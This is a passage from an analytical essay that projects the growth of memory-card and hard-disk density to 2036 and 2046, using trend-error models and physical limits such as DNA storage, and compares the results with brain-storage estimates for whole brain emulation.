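A raw scan is even larger. Zanichelli and colleagues consider images with a resolution of 10 nanometres and 2 bytes per point, which amount to 16 quadrillion bits per cubic millimetre of brain. Existing compression methods can shrink this 128-fold without harming the reconstruction of neurons, but the remaining 125 trillion bits are still about fifty times what a cubic millimetre of KIOXIA's flash array can hold.

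The memories alone are cheap to store. AI Impacts' *Cost of human-level information storage* (2015) estimated a cost of $300 to $3,000 for 10 to 100 TB at $30 per terabyte. At the early 2026 disk price, the same amount of storage would cost $250 to $2,500.

Published estimates of the data needed for an emulation also contain a large error. The roadmap's appendix gives 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits for a model with 10¹¹ neurons, 10⁴ compartments per neuron and 14 one-byte values per compartment. But those numbers multiply to 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits, or 14,000 TB, which is close to the figure for the electrophysiology level. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the larger figure as the top of the roadmap's range.

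### Processing power and the 2014 model

Sandberg and Bostrom expected storage to become affordable before processing power did. They measured processing in FLOPS, arithmetic operations per second on numbers with a fractional part. An electrophysiology emulation needs about 10²² FLOPS to run in real time. By their estimate, a million dollars would buy that in 2033 if prices followed the trend for supercomputers, or in 2068 on the slower trend for ordinary computers. For the spiking network emulation, which needs 10¹⁸ FLOPS, the dates were 2019 and 2042.

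Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, used this ordering in a forecast of when the first emulation would arrive. The model randomly draws a level of detail (centred on electrophysiology), a computing budget between a million and a billion dollars, a future path for the price of computing, and dates for success in brain scanning and neuroscience. The emulation arrives when the last requirement is met. Sandberg left out storage because that requirement was "very likely fulfilled many years before the corresponding processing requirements".

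In 100,000 runs of the model, the median arrival date for brain emulation was 2064, and half of the successful runs gave dates between 2053 and 2080. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of them, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. The model assumes that the scientific problems can be solved, and Sandberg warned that its results largely reflect his own guesses.

Later supercomputers partly undermine the decision to leave out storage. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 with El Capitan, an American machine of the 2020s that has about 42,400 times the processing power but only 540 times the memory. El Capitan performs 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, enough for the roadmap's spiking network, but its 5,400 TB of fast memory is only two-thirds of what that network needs.

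The original order still holds at finer levels. El Capitan has more than half the memory needed for electrophysiology but would need about 5,700 times its current processing power. Sandberg's model is centred on that level, so the omission probably has little effect on its median date. It matters more for the earliest dates, which often depend on a coarse model being enough. Zanichelli and colleagues consider memory capacity and the connections between chips, rather than raw processing, the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains.

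### The 2013 forecast for 2025

In *Moore's Law, Part 3*, a post on Google's research blog, Benard (2013) extrapolated the chip industry's planning tables to 2025. Benard expected a terabyte of RAM to cost less than $100, 4-terabit flash chips to be in production and processors to have about 100 billion transistors. The processor forecast came true, at least if graphics processors count, since Nvidia's Blackwell chips, on sale by 2025, have 208 billion transistors on two dies.

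The RAM price forecast was far too low. Battle Penguin gives prices of $1,410 to $2,690 per terabyte for RAM bought in 2025, before the worst of the shortage, which is 14 to 27 times the forecast. By March 2026, prices were more than 100 times the forecast.

Benard's number was too low even by the industry tables it was based on. They projected a production cost of about 0.002 microcents per bit, or $160 per terabyte (8 trillion bits). Retail prices also include the manufacturer's and the shop's margins, but these cannot explain most of a 9- to 17-fold gap.

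The 2008 roadmap also required a price of $100 per terabyte for electrophysiology in 2019. Benard allowed six more years, but the forecast still failed because it required RAM to become 100 times cheaper in twelve years, just after the long decline in RAM prices had slowed. Flash did reach that price, costing $90 per terabyte in January 2022, according to DigiPen.

Whether the flash forecast was right depends on what counts as a chip. KIOXIA's largest die in 2025 held 2 terabits, half of the 4 terabits Benard predicted, and the five-bit-per-cell die that Solidigm plans to present in 2027 holds 2.5 terabits. But KIOXIA's 32-die package of 2025, which a buyer would also call a chip, holds 64 terabits.

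Storage density did not keep the die below 4 terabits. At the density of Samsung's densest 2025 chip, 28.5 gigabits per square millimetre, a 4-terabit die would measure about 12 by 12 millimetres. Manufacturers can get the same capacity by stacking two smaller dies, so that a defect ruins less silicon.

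## Projecting density to 2036 and 2046

If the density of memory cards keeps growing at its average rate since 2015, the best card of 2036 will store about 790 billion bits per cubic millimetre, eight times as much as in 2026, and the best card of 2046 will store about 6.4 trillion. A reasonable 95% range is a factor of about 8 either way for 2036 and about 35 for 2046. However, today's kind of flash cell could not reach the 2046 value, no matter how tightly manufacturers packed the cells.

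### How wrong trend lines usually are

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well past trends predict later ones. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each one, they went back to an earlier year and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, using only the five yearly changes before it. This procedure, called hindcasting, gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with real costs.

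Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year raises expected costs in every later year. In the more common method of fitting a straight line, costs are expected to return to the line after a bad year. The drift is the average yearly change, which depends only on the first and last values in the data.

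The same model can describe density, with the drift pointing up instead of down. The variance of the forecast error, measured in natural logarithms, is

**variance = K² × (t + t² / m)**

where *K* is the volatility (the standard deviation of the yearly shocks), *t* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift. With a *K* of 0.15, density in a typical year ends up about 15% above or below where the trend would have put it.

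The *t* inside the brackets comes from future shocks, which add up year by year. The *t*²/*m* comes from not knowing the true drift. The drift is estimated by an average over *m* years, which has a variance of *K*²/*m*, and a forecast *t* years ahead multiplies any error in that estimate by *t*. With 11 years of data, the two terms are about equal ten years ahead, at 10 and 9.1. Twenty years ahead they are 20 and 36.4, so most of the uncertainty comes from the drift.

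The real errors grew with time much as this formula predicts, but their mean square was about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond explain this by shocks that carry over: a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. They add a parameter θ, the fraction of each shock that recurs the year after, and the variance becomes

**variance = K² × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (t + t²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)**

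A θ of 0.63 matches the observed errors well. For a ten-year forecast made from 11 years of data, it widens the standard deviation by a third. That may be slightly too much for density, because some of the correlation could come from averaging costs over a year, and a record density is not an average.

The ranges may also be too narrow. Farmer and Lafond dropped the 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement, but a forecaster doesn't know in advance which technologies will stall. Even among the 53 they kept, progress more than about 11 years ahead tended to be a little slower than forecast.

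### Memory cards in 2036

The largest microSD card held 200 GB in 2015 and holds 2 TB in 2026. That is a tenfold rise in 11 years, or 23% a year. The target of 100 petabytes in 1,500 cubic centimetres, which nothing known about synapses supports, requires another factor of 5.5:

**years = ln 5.5 / ln 1.233 ≈ 8.1**

At this rate cards reach the target around 2035. The table adds a slower and a faster scenario.

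| Growth per year | Target reached | Bits per mm³ in 2036 | Bits per mm³ in 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2044 | 250 billion | 650 billion |
| 23% | 2035 | 790 billion | 6.4 trillion |
| 30% | 2033 | 1.3 trillion | 18 trillion |

Both alternatives have precedents. The Federal Reserve (2015) reported that the areal density of the best hard disks grew 30% a year from 2003 to 2010 and roughly 10% a year afterward. In 2017 Fontana and colleagues put the growth of flash at 33% a year and saw no sign of a slowdown. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) lists improvement rates that Benson and Magee calculated for 28 technologies, including 43% a year for information storage on chips, 32% for magnetic storage and 27% for optical storage. At 43%, cards would reach the target in 2031, but by 2036 they would be denser than KIOXIA's newest flash array is today, with no room for circuits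 or plastic.

The slow scenario deserves more weight than its place in the table suggests, because it matches recent growth. Cards reached 1 TB in 2019, and their capacity has only doubled since, growing 10% a year. Nearly all of the faster growth came before 2019.

Card capacities rise in jumps, so a short period can make growth look much faster or slower than it is. Cards went from 32 GB in 2010 to 1 TB in 2019, or 47% a year. Extending that trend in 2019 would have predicted a card of about 14.5 TB in 2026, seven times the actual capacity. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts improved as they used more years of data, up to the 16 they could test, which supports using the average since 2015, 23% a year, rather than the more recent 10%. That average will rise to 28% if the 4 TB cards that manufacturers have announced go on sale in 2027.

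### How wide the range is

With a *K* of 0.15, the value Farmer and Lafond measured for solar panels, the simple formula gives a ten-year variance of

**0.15² × (10 + 10² / 11) ≈ 0.43**

The standard deviation is 0.66 in natural logarithms. Multiplying it by 1.96 and converting back from logarithms gives a 95% range of a factor of 3.6 either way, or 220 billion to 2.8 trillion bits per cubic millimetre.

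But *K* differs a lot between technologies, so the value for solar panels may not apply to memory cards. It was 0.38 for the cost of DRAM and 0.32 for the cost of hard disks. Costs also respond to shortages and gluts, so density should be steadier. The chips described earlier support this. Their areal densities from 2017 to 2026 imply a *K* of only about 0.08, although that estimate comes from six hand-picked chips.

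The same calculation for the record cards of 2015, 2016, 2019 and 2026 gives about 0.36. This estimate is very rough because it uses only three intervals, and it is probably too high for this purpose. A manufacturer that could fit 1.3 TB into a card may wait until it can sell 2 TB. The wait then looks like a negative shock and the launch like a positive one, but the two cancel instead of accumulating.

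Farmer and Lafond offer a way to choose between these values. Across their technologies, faster improvement went with higher volatility, approximately as

**K = 0.02 + 0.76 × drift**

Growth of 23% a year corresponds to a drift of 0.21, and the line gives a value of 0.18 for that drift. This is the best single value available for cards, because it is based on many technologies and lies between the two direct estimates. The table shows how much the choice of value matters.

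| K | Based on | Ten-year factor, simple formula | Ten-year factor, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | Areal density of flash chips | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.15 | Cost of solar panels | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| 0.18 | Typical technology improving at this rate | 4.7 | 7.8 |
| 0.36 | Record memory cards | 22 | 61 |

With a *K* of 0.18 and correlated shocks, the range for 2036 runs from 100 billion to 6.1 trillion bits per cubic millimetre. The bottom is almost exactly today's density, so ten years without progress would be unlikely but plausible. A higher *K* would give even lower values, which makes sense for a price but hardly for a record density, since manufacturers would still know how to make a 2 TB card.

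Farmer and Lafond also use the model to calculate the probability that one technology will overtake another by a given year. The same calculation, with a fixed target of 100 petabytes in 1,500 cubic centimetres in place of the competitor, gives cards about a 15% chance of reaching the target by 2031, 65% by 2036 and 90% by 2045. These probabilities do not account for physical limits.

### Twenty years ahead

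The central forecast for 2046 is 6.4 trillion bits per cubic millimetre, which corresponds to a card of about 130 TB. The simple formula with a *K* of 0.15 puts the uncertainty at a factor of 9 in either direction. With a *K* of 0.18 and correlated shocks, the factor is 35, and the range of 180 billion to 220 trillion bits per cubic millimetre is too wide to support much more than the conclusion that cards will probably have improved.

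A forecast to 2036 or 2046 also has to allow for a change of storage medium. *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2008) argues for tracking a function, such as storing information, instead of a particular device. Koh and Magee's 2006 study assembled about a century of data on information technology, including the number of bits stored per unit of volume on punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks and optical disks. Information technology improved 19–37% a year, depending on the function and the measure, and new devices replaced old ones without large breaks in the trend. *The Progress in Wireless Data Transport* (Amaya and Magee, 2008) summarizes the results for information and energy technology together. All 14 measures grew exponentially, and none showed a lasting slowdown as it approached a limit.

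If the best portable storage improved at those rates for 20 years, it would hold between 3 and 53 trillion bits per cubic millimetre in 2046. The card forecast falls near the lower end of that range. Koh and Magee say their approach is not meant for short-term forecasts or particular devices, so it is of little help with the 2036 figure.

Their data may not even show steady exponential growth. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) fitted a more flexible curve to the same records and found that doubling times had shrunk in all six series, including bits per volume. They could reject a constant growth rate but could not determine what should replace it. One curve that fitted well goes to infinity at a finite date, which is physically impossible. Another has a single change of growth rate, and a third has a growth rate that itself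 grows exponentially. All three pass close to the historical data but diverge widely after that.

Density growth slowed after 2010 for hard disks and after 2019 for memory cards, so later data give no reason to choose one of the accelerating curves. A constant rate is a compromise between a century of accelerating growth and the recent slowdown. Farmer and Lafond consider it a reasonable approximation for periods of up to about 50 years.

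### Where the ceilings are

A random walk has no ceiling, but storage media do. An S-curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off, can be fitted to estimate that ceiling, but the early part of the curve contains almost no information about its top. Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, fitted one to Moore's original data on components per chip. The curve levelled off below 10,000, whereas chips had reached about a billion by 2008.

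Sandberg used S-curves to include physical limits in his forecast of brain emulation. He fitted them to many random samples of Koh and Magee's data on computing power per dollar. By 2100 nearly all the curves had levelled off, but the 90% range still spanned a factor of more than 10³⁷. Because the fitted ceilings vary so widely, a useful ceiling for storage density has to come from the physics and construction of the medium.

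A memory card that met the 100-petabyte target would hold 11 TB, or 44 of KIOXIA's newest 2-terabit dies. Each die covers a third of the card, so the dies could sit in two stacks of 22, with the remaining third of the surface free for the controller. With the dies ground to 35 micrometres, each stack would be 0.77 millimetres high in a card 1 millimetre thick. That leaves very little height for adhesive, wiring and plastic, so the target is roughly at the limit of what today's silicon allows.

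The central forecast for 2036 is a 16 TB card, which would need 65 of these dies. They would not fit in two stacks, so the dies have to improve as well. A 1,000-layer die, which Samsung hopes to make in about 2030, would help because more of its height would store data.

The forecast for 2046 is 6.4 trillion bits per cubic millimetre for the whole card, about 2.5 times the density of KIOXIA's present cell array alone, which holds at most 2.6 trillion. Thinner layers could raise the array's density by a third, and storing five bits per cell instead of four could raise it by another quarter, to about 4.3 trillion. So the trend can continue to 2046 only if manufacturers switch to much smaller cells, such as imec's trench design, or to another medium.

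*Color-Rule-Function Encoding for Combinatorial Memory* (Khitun, 2026) lists rough projections of density per unit area for several kinds of memory, rounded to powers of ten. The table compares three of these projections with current products. The ceiling for hard disks instead assumes one bit per grain of the smallest stable size, about 9 square nanometres.

| Medium | Gigabits per mm², latest | Projected or physical limit | Room for growth |
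|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | 0.04 | about 0.1 | 2.5 times |
| DRAM | 0.45 to 0.59 | about 10 | 17 to 22 times |
| Flash | 37.6 | more than 100 | at least 2.7 times |
| Hard disk | 3.3 | about 110 | 34 times |

The medium with the most room for growth will not necessarily grow fastest. Hard disks have plenty of room but have improved slowly for 15 years, because each step towards smaller grains needed a new way to write them. For flash, a limit on area matters less than it seems, because adding layers raises bits per area without making the array denser.

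### DNA and the distance to physical limits

DNA shows how much denser storage could become in principle. Each step along the double helix can store two bits. A step is about a third of a nanometre long and the helix is 2 nanometres wide, which gives it a volume of about one cubic nanometre. Allowing for some waste, DNA holds roughly one bit per cubic nanometre, or 10¹⁸ bits per cubic millimetre. Khitun gives the same number as the ultimate density of DNA storage, but per square millimetre, which would require a layer of DNA a millimetre thick.

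At this density, DNA would hold 100 petabytes in 0.8 cubic millimetres. That is nearly 400,000 times the density of KIOXIA's flash array and 10 million times that of a 2 TB card. If the density of cards grew 23% a year, it would not reach DNA's until just after 2100.

A working DNA store would be far less dense than pure DNA because it needs several copies of each strand, labels to find the right one, and chemicals and machinery to write and read them. But even if it kept 1,000 copies of everything and the DNA filled only 1% of its volume, it would hold 10 trillion bits per cubic millimetre, more than the central card forecast for 2046.

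Khitun notes that DNA storage is limited by how slowly DNA can be made and read. It is too slow for working memory and may never suit a portable device. Still, if storage density stops growing in the 2030s or 2040s, the reason will be cost or engineering, because matter can hold far more data, as DNA shows.

### The 2026 shortage and the effect of investment

The model also leaves out price. In 2026 AI data centres needed more memory than factories could make, and prices rose sharply. Early that year a terabyte of RAM cost $11,560 to $14,840, six to eight times the roughly $1,800 it would have cost if prices had kept falling by 15% a year after September 2022.

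The shortage is a useful test of the error formula. With Farmer and Lafond's *K* of 0.38 for DRAM, correlated shocks and 12 years of data, the 95% range after three and a half years extends a factor of about 7 above and below the forecast. The shortage was therefore extreme by the model's standards, but it does not refute the model.

The demand behind the shortage also changed which chips manufacturers built and for whom. Tom's Hardware relayed a report that KIOXIA had brought production of its 332-layer flash forward to 2026 to meet demand from AI data centres. The new chips would go into the highest-capacity products, while phones and PCs would keep using the 218-layer generation, perhaps until factories could make the newer chips with as few defects. Tom's Hardware's *Kioxia and Sandisk sample world's densest 3D NAND* adds that KIOXIA designed this generation for data centres, where density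 and speed matter more than cost.

Data centres are paying for denser chips, which should speed up growth in the density of flash chips. It may slow that growth in memory cards, which may get those chips later than they otherwise would. Technical problems can also limit density despite the demand. TrendForce reported that such problems made SK hynix settle for 375 layers instead of about 400.

If investment drives progress, a forecast based on production might be more accurate than one based on the calendar. Under Wright's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two approaches by hindcasting and finds Wright's law only slightly more accurate. When one method was badly wrong, the other usually erred in the same direction by a similar amount. Wright's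 law also requires a forecast of production, which is uncertain. The investment boom is therefore a reason to put a little more weight on the 30% scenario, but it hardly narrows the range.

### Growth rates compared with brain estimates

Uncertainty about growth in memory-card density affects only the 100-petabyte target. Cards passed the upper synaptic figure of 12 billion bits per cubic millimetre in 2016, and even the bottom of the range projected for 2036 is eight times that figure.

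The crossing date depends more on the brain estimate than on the growth rate. Raising growth from 10% to 30% a year moves the date for the 100-petabyte target by 11 years, from 2044 to 2033. Replacing that target with the synaptic figure moves the date by about 25 years, from 2035 to 2010. The density for the 100-petabyte target is 360 to 530 times the density for the synaptic figure, while the top of the ten-year card forecast is about 60 times the bottom.

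By 2046, however, the uncertainty about cards is larger than the gap between those two brain estimates, because the top of the projected range is more than 1,200 times the bottom. It is still far smaller than the millionfold gap between the synaptic and behavioural figures.

Growth still matters for hard disks when the estimate is based on real synapses. If capacity grows 8.5% a year from today's 44 TB, a drive would store about 2 billion bits per cubic millimetre in 2036. Farmer and Lafond's line gives a volatility of about 0.08 for such slow growth, which makes the 95% range a factor of 2.5 either way. Disks have about a 94% chance of passing the lower end of the synaptic figure by 2036 and a 75% chance of passing the upper end. Even by 2046, their chance of reaching the upper synaptic figure is about 11%.
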